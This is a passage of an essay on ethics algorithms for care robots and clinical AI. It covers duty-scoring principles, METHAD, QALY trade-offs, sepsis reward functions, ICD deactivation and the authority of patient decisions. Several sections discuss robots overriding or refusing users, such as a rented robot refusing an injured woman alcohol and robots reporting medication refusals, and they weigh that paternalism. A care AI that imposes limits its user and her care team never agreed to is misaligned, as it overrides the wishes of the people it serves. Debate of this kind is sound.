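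A defender could reply that emailing the nurse forces nothing on the patient. The nurse can still accept the refusal, and can judge it better than a robot can. This reply works if the patient objects only to taking the drug, but not if she also wanted to keep her decision private, because the robot scores autonomy and has no separate duty of confidentiality.

### A robot that weighs every action

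The Andersons think that even an ordinary choice, such as whether to recharge, has an ethical side, because a robot with a flat battery can't help anyone. So their later eldercare robot uses the same method for everything it does. In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) give it six actions and seven duties. Ten simple perceptions, such as "low battery", "refused medication" and "ignored warning", determine the scores.

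The table gives their worked example. It leaves out the duties to prevent harm, avoid a lack of interaction and prevent immobility, which score 0 for every action.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for work | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Remind** | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
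| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The robot chooses to remind the patient. Charging, reminding and looking for a task all total −1, so adding up the rows would not have settled the choice. The learned principle breaks the tie by ranking the robot's commitment to give the reminder above its battery and the good it might do elsewhere. Warning and notifying have autonomy scores of −1 and −2, so the robot needs a stronger reason for each step towards involving someone else.

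In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) ran the method on a simulated robot and a real one, showing that a robot can use a learned principle to choose among everyday actions as its circumstances change.

The Andersons check the principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the software's answers with those of ethicists facing the same dilemmas. In the test they report, five ethicists each answered 28 questions from several fields, including medication reminders. Their answers matched the software's in 123 of 140 cases, or about 88%.

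That is a respectable result for principles learned from a few cases. But the ethicists judged written dilemmas in which the relevant facts were already clear. The test doesn't measure whether a robot can tell a refusal from a mumbled "not now", or notice that a resident has hidden a tablet in her sleeve. It also doesn't show whether residents with such a robot are healthier, or feel more respected, than those reminded by a nurse.

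### METHAD and its network of factors

METHAD, a clinical ethics algorithm that Meier and colleagues published in 2022, also starts from the principles of Beauchamp and Childress. It advises on a wide range of hospital dilemmas, not just refusals. It uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of factors that raise or lower one another's values, whereas the Andersons' method produces a list of conditions.

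As *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* explains, some nodes in the network stand for facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult. Others stand for broader ideas, such as beneficence. Each connection has a weight, so some factors influence the result more than others. In a typical map of this kind, the value of node i at the next step is:

xᵢ(t + 1) = f(Σ wⱼᵢ xⱼ(t))

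Here wⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from node j to node i, and f scales the total to a range such as 0 to 1. The program repeats the step until the values settle, then reads the value of the node that stands for going ahead with the treatment.

As an invented example of a single step, suppose beneficence has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.6 towards treatment, while autonomy has a value of 0.8 and a weight of 0.9 against it. The total is 0.54 − 0.72 = −0.18, which the logistic function converts to about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 0.5 is the dividing line, the advice is narrowly against treatment. If the patient seems a little confused and the value for autonomy falls to 0.5, the result rises to about 0.52, and the advice is narrowly for treatment.

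Meier and colleagues trained the weights on cases that ethicists had rated. METHAD agreed with the ethicists in about nine in ten of the training cases, but in only about three in four new ones. The gap suggests that some of what it learned applied only to the training cases. One wrong answer in four may be tolerable in an adviser that a doctor can overrule, but it would be alarming in a robot that acts on its own.

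METHAD's network handles gradual differences more naturally than the Andersons' clauses and can take in many more facts, but the reasons for its output are harder to inspect. When the Andersons' robot emails a nurse, it can report which clause led it to do so, and an engineer can trace that clause back to the cases behind it. METHAD can show which nodes were active, but its output depends on many weights at once, and nobody chose any individual weight for a moral reason.

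### A robot with an adjustable character

The Andersons' approach and METHAD both aim for answers that experts share. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) instead starts from the observation that places differ in what they expect of a robot. It describes a simulated care robot with adjustable character traits, so a care home can change the weight the robot gives to a resident's autonomy or wellbeing without reprogramming it.

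In one of its test cases, a patient refuses medicine and the robot has three options. A simplified version with invented scores shows how the adjustment works. Each option has one score for autonomy and one for wellbeing, and the character determines how much each score counts toward the total.

| Option | Autonomy | Wellbeing | Total if autonomy counts for 70% | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
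| Accept | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.76** | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Remind later | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | **0.65** | 0.63 |
| Report | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.60 | **0.76** |

The study gave the robot four characters, tested them in six cases and asked two ethicists to rate its responses. The robot behaved differently in the same situation when its character changed, which was the main aim. Two raters are too few to show which character is best, or even whether ethicists in general would find the responses acceptable.

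Someone also has to choose the robot's setting. A care home that fears being sued might set it to report more readily, while a resident who values her privacy would set it to report less. The design makes this choice visible, which is better than hiding it in the code, but it doesn't determine who should make the final decision.

Some other recent designs also avoid committing the robot to one moral view. Chen, Arkin and colleagues, in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, draw cases from several ethical theories because people don't agree on which is correct. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* discusses guidance based on the agent's character, the deed and its consequences. One of its examples, nearly the reverse of the refusal case, concerns when a robot should dispense medicine the patient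 hasn't asked for.

### Where the scores come from

All of these methods need numbers before they can start, and small changes to the numbers can change the answer. The Andersons' own cases show how much depends on the scale. Anderson and colleagues say that simply giving each duty a fixed weight can't capture how the duties relate. With their scores, this is true. Let n, b and r be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy:

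- The religious refusal requires 3r > 4n + 4b, so r must be more than 1.33 times n + b.
- The chemotherapy refusal requires 2n + 2b > 2r, so r must be less than n + b.

No set of positive weights can do both. But if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +5 instead of +2, weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 would give the right answer in all four training cases. A complicated principle seems necessary partly because the scoring makes full autonomy worth only one more point than partial autonomy. That choice is a moral judgement, possibly a reasonable one, made before any learning begins.

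The Andersons reply that ethicists, not programmers, supply the scores, and that their software, GenEth, helps ethicists notice mistakes. If two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, GenEth flags a contradiction. The ethicist must then change an answer, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale. For example, an ethicist who noticed that reporting was acceptable in one case but wrong in another with the same scores could add a duty of confidentiality to account for the woman's wish for privacy.

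A utilitarian, who thinks that only consequences matter, would object to the training cases and may want the worker to try again with the religious patient, since he will otherwise die. The principle was learned from the opposite answer, so it can't be used to show that the utilitarian is wrong.

Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* that the more principles a robot has, the more often they conflict, and that any rule for settling conflicts will probably create new conflicts in situations nobody foresaw. They want robots to pay attention to the particular person and her relationships as well as to principles. In the refusal case, this could begin with asking the patient why she refused, which none of the scoring schemes includes as a separate action.

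### Cases on which experts disagree

Anderson and Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply to critics, they recommend keeping people involved in such decisions.

Leaving the decision to a person works well for MedEthEx, which can notify a doctor that it has no answer. It works less well for a robot in the woman's room, because the robot would have to tell that person about her refusal. If ethicists disagree about whether the robot should report her, then reporting her isn't neutral, and neither is staying silent, because that delays the dose further.

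The policy is easier to follow before the robot starts work. A care home could decide not to have the robot deliver a drug if staff and advisers can't agree on what should happen when a patient refuses it. A nurse would then bring the seizure tablets and the robot would bring the vitamins. The home would get less use out of the robot, but the disputed decisions would stay with people who can talk to the patient.

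### Judging whether a refusal is autonomous

The calculation for the seizure tablets supports Hutler and colleagues' wariness of letting a robot judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous. One extra point for autonomy changed the result from "try again" to "accept", although the risk of a severe seizure stayed the same. To award that point, the robot would have to assess what the patient understands, whether her daughter is pressing her, and whether pain or fear is shaping her decision, which even nurses who have known her for years can get wrong.

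The two mistakes differ in how much harm they can do. Suppose that residents refuse a seizure drug 100 times, that 80 of the refusals are fully autonomous, and that the robot classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It will press 8 residents who have already made up their minds, and accept 2 refusals that rest on confusion or fear. The first mistake annoys a resident with an extra reminder, while the second could lead to a fatal seizure. The robot should need strong evidence before it treats a refusal as settled when skipping the drug is dangerous, but it hardly needs to judge a refusal when the resident is only skipping a vitamin.

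One reply to Hutler and colleagues is to let a person make the judgement, as MedEthEx does when the health worker supplies the details. The Nao robot avoids this judgement by assuming that the patient is a competent adult, but it then reports every harmful refusal, even the most carefully considered.

Ramanayake and Nallur suggest that the robot should perhaps always put a patient's wellbeing first if she is considered unable to make her own decisions, for example because of dementia. The robot would then rely on a note in her medical record instead of its own judgement. This is simple to program, but people with dementia can often still make some decisions, and may think more clearly in the morning than at night. If the note were permanent, the robot would put her wellbeing ahead of her wishes even when she could decide for herself.

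A more modest arrangement gives the robot only the parts of the task it can do reliably. It could ask the woman whether she knows what the tablets are for and why she doesn't want them, then pass on her exact words if the nurse must know when she refuses that drug. A nurse can learn much more from "They make me too sleepy to read" than from an autonomy score of +1, and the explanation may lead to a different drug instead of an argument. The woman would also need to know in advance which refusals the robot will report, so she doesn't confide in it thinking it will keep them private.

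## Trading length of life against quality of life

The woman refuses her seizure tablets because they make her too sleepy to read. She accepts some risk of dying sooner in return for better days. The Andersons' scores record her decision as one extra point for autonomy but do not measure this trade. Health economists measure it with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies each year of life by a weight for health. A machine that plans treatment makes the same trade, even if its designers never chose a weight, because the objective they train it on implies one.

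### The QALY and the time trade-off

A weight of 1 stands for full health, and 0 for a state that is as bad as death. Some people judge a state to be worse than death, in which case its weight is negative. For a life that passes through several states, the total is:

QALYs = Σ wᵢ × tᵢ

Here tᵢ is the time spent in state i, in years, and wᵢ is the weight of that state.

The weights often come from the *time trade-off*, in which an interviewer asks people how much of their life they would give up to be healthy. Pallimed (2009), a blog on palliative medicine, describes a trial that put such questions to 404 people in hospital with heart failure. A nurse first asked whether they would prefer two years in their current health or one day in excellent health. In a time trade-off, the interviewer then varies the time in excellent health until the person finds the two options equally good. The weight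 is the time in excellent health divided by the time in current health. If a patient thinks 18 months in excellent health is as good as two years as she is now, her weight is 18 ÷ 24 = 0.75.

Suppose a patient can have two years in poor health with one treatment or one year in good health with another. The good year has a weight of 0.9.

| Weight of poor health | Two years in poor health | One year in good health | Choice by QALYs | Choice by survival alone |
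|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | One year | Two years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Two years | Two years |

The order reverses when poor health has a weight of 0.45. A patient with a weight of 0.4 would trade two years in poor health for 9.6 healthy months, while one with a weight of 0.5 would want 12. That difference of about ten weeks in a hypothetical trade is enough to change the treatment. A machine scored on survival alone chooses the longer life for both patients, and would do so even at a weight of 0.01.

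The calculation also assumes that a month in a given state is worth the same however long the state lasts, but many people don't value time that way. Almost half of the Australian adults interviewed for *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* made choices or gave reasons that implied a *maximal endurable time*. They preferred a very poor state to immediate death, but wanted to spend less time in it rather than more. Their limits ranged from three months to two years.

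No single weight can describe such a person's preferences. If the weight is positive, two years in the state always rank above three months, and if it is negative, immediate death ranks above both. The problem matters most when a very poor state lasts. Hakimjavadi, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that severe, permanent impairment among residents of long-term care often came near the end of life, but that a minority lived with it for years.

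### How a training objective sets the trade-off

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward. Researchers in intensive care usually train it on the records of past patients, because experimenting on patients would be unethical. The program estimates how much reward each treatment leads to for patients in each condition and recommends the treatment with the highest estimate, so anything the reward leaves out has no effect on the recommendation.

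The best-known early example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. The system learned from the records of 96,000 American patients, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. The system earned credits for each patient who lived and lost credits for each who died, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*.

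A reward of this kind still appears in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), which gives +15 if the patient survives and −15 if she dies. If p is the chance of survival, the expected reward at the end of treatment is:

15p − 15(1 − p) = 30p − 15

Suppose 62% of patients survive with treatment A, most of them bedbound, and 60% survive with treatment B, most of them able to walk home. A scores 3.6 and B scores 3.0, so the program recommends A based on this part of the reward. To recommend B, it would need another reward term that accounts for the survivors' condition.

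That system also subtracts 0.125 from the reward for every point by which the patient worsens on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a scale from 0 to 24. It also subtracts reward if lactate, a warning sign in the blood, goes up or if the treatment breaks sepsis guidelines. But a patient who went from the best SOFA score to the worst would lower the reward by only 3 points, a tenth of the difference between the rewards for survival and death. *medDreamer* (2025) also combines changes in SOFA and lactate with a reward for survival at the end, using weights that clinicians set.

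Other recent work removes survival from the reward. *medR* (2026) points out that a robust patient may survive bad treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment, so a program trained only on the outcome can misjudge the treatment. It adds that maximising survival may reduce the patient's wellbeing. It bases its own reward on the patient's immediate physical condition and uses mortality only to check whether that reward leads to good treatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also bases its sepsis reward on organ failure. These rewards give the program more frequent feedback than a single result at the end, but a patient with working kidneys and normal blood pressure may still have a poor quality of life, for example if she can't recognise her daughter.

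Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, come closer to quality of life. A language model read the discharge summary of each patient and scored the whole course of the illness from 1 to 5:

- **1:** death after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed
- **2:** death after a long or largely irreversible illness
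- **3:** survival with severe, unresolved complications, or close to death
- **4:** survival with partial recovery
- **5:** survival with a good recovery

The team then trained a reward that ranks patients in the same order, using 25,370 intensive care stays. The resulting treatment policy was associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, while mortality was similar to that of policies rewarded for outcomes alone. These are estimates from old records, since the policy was not used to treat any patients.

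The scale distinguishes a good recovery from a poor one, which a reward for survival alone cannot do. But it ranks every survival above every death, so any weight it implies for life after sepsis is above 0. It also ranks a death after a long struggle above a quick death. That ranking makes sense for judging medical care, because a quick death may have been avoidable, but it is a doubtful guide to what patients want.

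Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, made the trade-off explicit. They used 47,144 intensive care stays to train two policies for sedatives and painkillers. One policy aimed only to reduce reported pain, while the other also aimed to prevent death up to 30 days after discharge. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, the penalty that the joint policy minimises is:

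w₁ × (average pain as a share of the maximum) + w₂ × (1 if the patient dies)

The team required the weight on death, w₂, to be larger than the weight on pain, w₁, so that a death would always count for more than any amount of pain. They settled on w₂ = 10w₁. This makes sparing a patient the worst possible pain throughout her stay worth a rise of 10 percentage points in her risk of death. Lowering her average pain from 5 to 4 on a ten-point scale is worth one percentage point. A patient could reasonably want a different rate, but the team chose its final settings by how well the networks fitted the data.

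Patients were slightly more likely to die when their doctors' doses resembled the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.119), and less likely to die when the doses resembled the joint policy (−0.316). The policies differed mainly in how they responded to patients with many other illnesses. The correlations don't prove that either policy would change the death rate, because doctors may already give dying patients different doses. They do show that two programs trained on the same records can recommend care with very different correlations with death when their rewards differ by one term.

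Designers don't have to fix the weight given to each goal during training. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, tested programs that learn a range of policies, so that a clinician can choose the balance between goals when using them. Their two goals were survival and a short hospital stay, and a short stay mostly saves the hospital resources. But the same method could in principle use weights chosen by the patient. None of the rewards described here yet includes the patient's own judgement of what her life would be like if she survived.

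### What patients say they would give up

Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, asked 414 patients in four American hospitals time trade-off questions. On average, patients valued a year in their current health the same as 9.7 months in excellent health, which gives a weight of 0.81.

A machine that used the average of 0.81 for every patient would misjudge two very different groups. Of these patients, 68.6% would give up at most one month of a year for good health, while 6% would prefer two weeks or less of good health to a full year in their current condition.

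It could not easily infer the right weight from how well a patient seemed, either. Only about 31% of patients rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, so many people with mediocre health still refused to trade much time for better health. The correlation between the two answers was 0.28, so the quality-of-life rating accounted for only about 8% of the variation in willingness to trade. Relatives often misjudged that willingness too. Tsevat and colleagues concluded that doctors should ask patients themselves, although their study could include only patients well enough to understand the question.

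Treatment itself can also be a burden. Fried and colleagues (2002), in *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients*, questioned 226 people aged 60 or over with cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each was to imagine that they would die without a treatment. Nearly everyone (98.7%) would accept a treatment of low burden, such as a short stay with few tests, if it restored their current health. The researchers then changed the terms for the people who had accepted:

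| Change to the treatment or its result | Share who would now refuse |
|---|---|
| High burden, with a long stay and invasive procedures | 11.2% |
| Survival with severe physical impairment | 74.4% |
| Survival with cognitive impairment | 88.8% |

A system rewarded only for survival would recommend treatment in every row. In the last row, that would go against the stated wishes of almost nine in ten people. When the bad result was possible rather than certain, fewer people accepted treatment as that result became more likely, and a risk of impairment deterred them more than an equal risk of death.

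Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern asked 180 seriously ill patients in a Philadelphia hospital to compare various states directly with death. More than 60% rated each of three states as equal to or worse than death: being incontinent, being confined to bed and depending on a ventilator. *Worse than death?* (Albert, 2016) reports that fewer than 15% said this of using a wheelchair, having constant moderate pain or being unable to leave the house. A designer who treated all severe disabilities as much the same would miss this difference.

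In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, Rubin advises against taking patients' answers literally. People asked only about incontinence may forget what they would still enjoy. Most of those she interviewed were not in the states they were judging, and people often adapt to conditions they once expected to find unbearable. Tsevat also suspects that adaptation explains why his patients would give up so little time for better health, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*. In an earlier study, he found that the answers of people with HIV or AIDS stayed stable even as the disease progressed.

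Adaptation helps explain why the two sets of results differ. Tsevat's patients were valuing the health they already had, while most of Rubin's were imagining a loss. A robot should therefore respect a person's refusal of life on a ventilator, but not treat it as permanent if she has since spent a month on one and can say how she finds it.

Patients also care about how their life ends. When doctors ask seriously ill people to choose, most put relief of pain and suffering ahead of a longer life (Rubin, Buehler and Halpern, 2020, *Seriously Ill Patients' Willingness to Trade Survival Time*). Someone with that preference might well rank a quick death above a long struggle, the reverse of their order on the five-point sepsis scale.

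Patients and healthy people trade length of life against quality of life differently. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, patients with this skin cancer would give up an average of 3 years of life to be in perfect health until they died, while healthy people would give up 4 and physicians 5. When the choice was between 16 weeks with moderate side effects and 8 weeks with mild ones, 44% of the patients chose the longer life, compared with 26% of the healthy people and 17% of the health professionals. A healthy engineer or doctor who imagines being ill to decide how a robot should weigh length against quality of life may therefore undervalue a longer life.

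How much survival time patients would give up depends on the harm they would avoid. According to *Patient and caregiver benefit‐risk preferences for nonmetastatic castration‐resistant prostate cancer treatment*, men with prostate cancer would give up 8.7 months of survival to have mild instead of moderate cognitive problems, but only another 3.6 months to go from mild problems to none. A reward function with a fixed penalty for each step of impairment would give the two improvements equal value.

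These differences are large enough to reverse medical advice for two patients whose disease is equally severe. *A theoretical decision model to help inform advance directive discussions* calculates whether people with chronic lung disease should accept intubation, in which doctors put a breathing tube into the windpipe. In the model, refusal is the better choice for someone with mild disease if she would give up at least a year of life to avoid a month of complications. For people with severe disease, refusal is nearly always better, except for those who would give up less than three weeks to avoid such a month, or less than two months to avoid living permanently in an institution.

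### The defibrillator at the end of life

Millar (2016), in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, describes a hypothetical patient called Jane. She received an ICD almost ten years ago, and it has saved her life twice. She is now dying of pancreatic cancer and asks that nobody try to restart her heart and that someone switch off the ICD so that it cannot shock her as she dies. Her team agrees not to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). But the physician in charge of the device refuses to deactivate it, because he regards this as actively removing care and so as a kind of assisted suicide.

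A simple QALY calculation would support leaving the device on. If a shock gave her two more weeks at a weight of 0.3, she would gain 2/52 × 0.3, or about 0.012 QALYs. Even if the shock made the following hour so bad that its weight fell to −1, she would lose only about 0.00015 QALYs. The gain is nearly 80 times the loss because the formula multiplies suffering by its duration, and a shock is brief.

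This calculation leaves out the peace of mind Jane asked for. If fear of the shocks lowers the weight of her last eight weeks from 0.3 to 0.1, she loses 8/52 × 0.2, or about 0.031 QALYs. That is more than the shock could add, so switching the device off is now the better choice. These numbers are invented, but a formula that counts only what happens after the arrhythmia would get her case wrong with any numbers.

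Jane is also a capable adult refusing a treatment, and she would be entitled to refuse it even if the extra weeks were good ones. Millar argues that a device that settles such a question without its user's input treats her paternalistically, as doctors once did when they made end-of-life decisions for their patients. He accepts that some decisions need no further permission, such as a nurse's choice among the usual drugs once a patient has agreed to intensive care. But when the course of treatment changes, someone must ask the patient again. Jane agreed to the ICD when it could give her years of life, which it can no longer do.

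The physician's objection depends on a distinction between withdrawing and withholding treatment, which Beauchamp and Childress reject. The objection is particularly weak here because he has already accepted that nobody should perform CPR. An ICD shock has the same purpose as CPR, and Jane refuses both for the same reason. Switching off the device does not stop her heart, because the device was only postponing an existing danger.

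Professional guidance supports Jane's request. The Heart Rhythm Society, an American body of heart-rhythm specialists, stated in 2010 that deactivating an ICD at a patient's request is ethically and legally permissible and is neither assisted suicide nor euthanasia. A clinician who objects on grounds of conscience need not do it personally, but must involve a colleague who will. Jane's physician may therefore decline to deactivate the device himself, but he may not leave it on against her wishes. The 2017 American guideline on ventricular arrhythmias recommends that clinicians discuss deactivating shocks with patients nearing the end of life, and that patients learn about this option before they receive the device.

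A technician can turn off the shocks without surgery, using an external programmer, and leave on any pacing that keeps a slow heart beating. In an emergency, a magnet taped over the chest suspends the shocks on most models. Jane could also keep the painless antitachycardia pacing and have only the shocks turned off, although someone should ask whether she wants her life extended at all.

The ICD detects heart rhythms, so it cannot detect that the patient has cancer or has changed her mind. Until someone reprograms it, its settings will still reflect the goal that suited her ten years ago.

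### Resuscitation by a robot

Chest-compression machines already exist, but a paramedic or nurse decides to use one, straps it on and starts it. No care robot appears to decide for itself whether to perform CPR. In the nearest research, a robot advises a doctor, who makes the decision. *Interaction Design Patterns for Social Robot Assistance of Moral Decisions in Healthcare* (Jaishankar, 2020) presents a robot that monitors a patient and confronts a doctor with the moral problem of whether to resuscitate. In one version, the humanoid Pepper protested in words, and in another it added gestures of distress. The experiment tested how people who watched these scenes perceived the robot.

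A robot that acts distressed may help a hurried doctor stop and think, but it may also pressure the doctor to resuscitate a patient who has refused it. If the robot protests only when a doctor lets someone die, it favours length of life, just as a survival reward does. It would be fairer if the robot also protested when a doctor was about to resuscitate someone against a valid instruction.

A care robot that can perform CPR might find a resident without a pulse. Unlike Baum and colleagues' hospital robot, it doesn't have to choose between patients. Starting CPR is the better default when nobody has recorded an instruction, as it usually is for hospital staff. The resident's brain starts to suffer damage within minutes if the robot waits for a nurse, whereas a nurse who arrives with an order not to resuscitate can stop the robot after it has started.

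But chest compressions often break ribs, and a frail resident who survives may be left in one of the states that many of Rubin's patients dreaded. If she has a valid order refusing CPR, even a brief attempt gives her the treatment she refused. The robot therefore needs to have checked for an order before her heart stops, because searching her records afterward would delay CPR and lower her chance of survival. A care home that cannot keep these orders up to date should not give the robot this job.

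### Walking, eating and drinking at one's own risk

Most people trade some safety for quality of life every day. An old woman who walks to the garden alone may fall, but she may value the walk more than the safety of staying in her chair. An article in The Conversation argues that an older person can rationally prefer living with the effects of a fall to being constantly watched and protected. If a care robot's purpose is to support independence, it should let a competent user take that risk. The article limits this to decisions that lead only to minor injury, and says that respecting them means the robot neither stops the person nor tells anyone else.

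The limit is hard to apply, because nobody knows before a walk whether a fall would cause a bruise or a broken hip. With QALYs, the robot's designers can at least compare the risk with the benefit. Suppose a resident's quality-of-life weight is 0.7 if she walks every day and 0.6 if the robot keeps her in her chair, and she would lose 0.4 QALYs in all if she broke a hip. Walking gains her 0.1 QALYs a year, so it is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25 percentage points, to her yearly risk of breaking a hip. If she cares little for the garden and gains only 0.01 QALYs a year, the added risk must be below 2.5 percentage points.

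Care homes usually see hip fractures in only a few per cent of their residents each year, so a resident who loves her walks has good reason to keep taking them. Sitting all day also weakens her legs, which makes a later fall more likely. But a robot scored on the number of falls would get no credit for her enjoyment or her strength, and would learn to keep her seated. It would be better for the robot to walk beside her, clear the path and help her if she falls.

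Eating can pose the same problem. Some people who have dementia or have had a stroke cannot swallow safely, and food or drink may enter their airway. Thickened drinks and puréed meals can reduce the risk, but many people dislike them. A woman near the end of her life may well prefer to eat toast and risk choking rather than eat puréed food for months. British speech and language therapists call an agreed plan to keep eating despite the danger *eating and drinking with acknowledged risks*.

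Helping her eat is harder for a robot than letting her walk, because the robot itself puts the food in her mouth. Choking can also kill within minutes, so there is no time to call someone from another floor. The robot would have to recognise choking at once and be able to clear her airway. If it cannot, the home can honour her choice by having a carer sit with her while she eats the toast, and leave the robot to help with softer food. This takes staff time, but it avoids restricting her diet because of the robot's limitations.

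Mia, another of Millar's hypothetical patients, is a 43-year-old alcoholic who has broken her pelvis and an arm. She rents a care robot called C-bot so she can recover at home. When she asks for more alcohol than its safety settings allow, it refuses. Millar thinks the choice is hers because she would fetch the drink herself if she could walk. He suspects such a limit would mainly protect the manufacturer from liability.

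The case for Mia is weaker than the case for the walker. Addiction may be shaping her choice, and alcohol can react with her painkillers and cause another fall. But stopping suddenly can also be dangerous for a heavy drinker, so cutting her off is not a safe default for the robot. Her care team could have discussed the limit with her before she took the robot home, when she could still have chosen to stay in hospital.

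### Objections to QALYs

If a year of a wheelchair user's life has a weight of 0.6, saving that person for ten years yields 6 QALYs, compared with 10 for a non-disabled person. Critics say this treats disabled people's lives as less worth saving. The weights may also be wrong. Only 18% of physicians imagined they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, but 92% of people who had one said they were glad, according to *Surrogate Wars*.

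One reply is to take the weights from people who live with the disability. If they put their weight at 0.95, the two lives count almost equally. But preventing the injury then appears to gain only 0.05 QALYs a year, so a hospital might spend too little on prevention. Another reply is to count every added year of life equally, whatever the person's disability, as the *equal value of life years gained* measure does. This removes the discrimination between patients, but it can't help one patient choose between ten years in pain and nine without it, because it ignores the quality of the added years.

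**Age.** A treatment that saves a 30-year-old usually yields more QALYs than one that saves an 80-year-old, because the younger patient has more years left. The philosopher John Harris objected in the 1980s that both patients have the same thing to lose, the rest of their lives. The health economist Alan Williams answered that everyone is entitled to a *fair innings*, a normal span of life in reasonable health, so someone who has already had one has a weaker claim than someone who may never get it. His argument supports giving priority to the young for reasons of fairness, so it doesn't justify simply counting years.

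QALYs are added up across people, so raising the quality-of-life weight of ten people by 0.1 for a year produces one QALY, the same as giving one dying person a year in full health. Many people think the dying person should come first. Economists can respond by asking the public how many small improvements would justify leaving one person to die, and adjusting the weights to match. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on which treatments the health service should fund, has since 2022 multiplied QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for the most severe conditions. Anyone who makes these adjustments accepts that simply adding up QALYs is not a complete account of fairness, though defenders of the method can reply that a health service with a limited budget must compare patients somehow.

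These objections apply mainly when a machine uses QALYs to choose between people. Jane's ICD, the lifting robot and the robot in the garden each compare different futures for one person. If the weights are that person's own, a low weight on one future does not give her lower priority than anyone else. The disability objection still applies if the weights come from healthy strangers, because the machine might treat her life as not worth prolonging when she thinks it is.

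A robot that looks after two residents has to compare them when both call at night, one in pain and the other after a fall. If it maximised QALYs, it would take account of their ages and disabilities and might regularly leave the older or more disabled resident until last. The care home can prevent this by having the robot answer the more urgent call first, or the earlier one if they are equally urgent, and use each resident's own weights only for choices about her own care.

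## Finding out and following what the patient wants

A robot can use a resident's values only if it knows what they are and whether she still holds them. In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, Millar calls a robot that makes moral choices for its user a *moral proxy*, borrowing the medical term for someone who decides on another person's behalf. He calls a case hard when each option is better in some respects and none is better overall. He objects that a robot is paternalistic if it settles such a case without asking its user, as he does with Jane's ICD. In a poll he cites, 77% of respondents said engineers did not have the moral authority to decide whether a driverless car should kill a child or its own passenger.

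For C-bot, the rented robot that limits how much alcohol it brings the injured Mia, Millar lists four ways to design the limit:

- The designers set it and tell Mia little about it.
- The designers set it and explain it to her in detail.
- Mia sets it in consultation with experts.
- Mia sets it alone and can override it.

He accepts only the last two, because a home nurse would also merely recommend drinking less. He would allow one safeguard. C-bot could give Mia a task about as hard as fetching a drink and refuse to serve her if she fails, because before her injury she could have drunk too much to walk to the kitchen for more.

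C-bot's limit can be defended on better grounds than the manufacturer's fear of lawsuits. Mia can't reach the alcohol now, so refusing her takes away nothing she would have without the robot. Bringing her the bottle would also be actively helping her drink, and a human carer could refuse to pour a sixth whisky for someone on opioid painkillers, because the combination can stop her breathing. Each glass also impairs the judgement that gives her request its authority. Millar's test only partly addresses this, because a heavy drinker may be steady enough to pass it with a dangerous amount of alcohol in her blood.

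This defence justifies a limit, but not one that the manufacturer sets alone. Mia could choose it with her nurse while she is sober, and C-bot would then be holding her to her own decision. If she tries to cancel the limit that evening, C-bot has to determine which of her two decisions counts.

### An order of authority

Medicine has an order of priority for deciding a patient's care, though laws differ in the details. A capable person's present decision comes first. If she can't decide, doctors look for an *advance directive*, a set of instructions she wrote while she still could. If there is none, or it doesn't fit the situation, a surrogate, usually a close relative, tries to decide as she would have, which ethicists call *substituted judgement*. A prediction from data would come next, although most proposals use it only to advise the surrogate. The last resort is the *best-interests standard*,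 which means choosing the option that does most for her overall wellbeing.

| Source | What the robot has to establish | How it can fail in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Present decision | She has the capacity to make this decision | She is unconscious or confused, or there is no time to ask |
| Advance directive | It is hers, it is still valid and it covers this situation | The file is missing, out of date or too vague |
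| Surrogate | This person has the authority to decide | Nobody answers the phone, or two relatives disagree |
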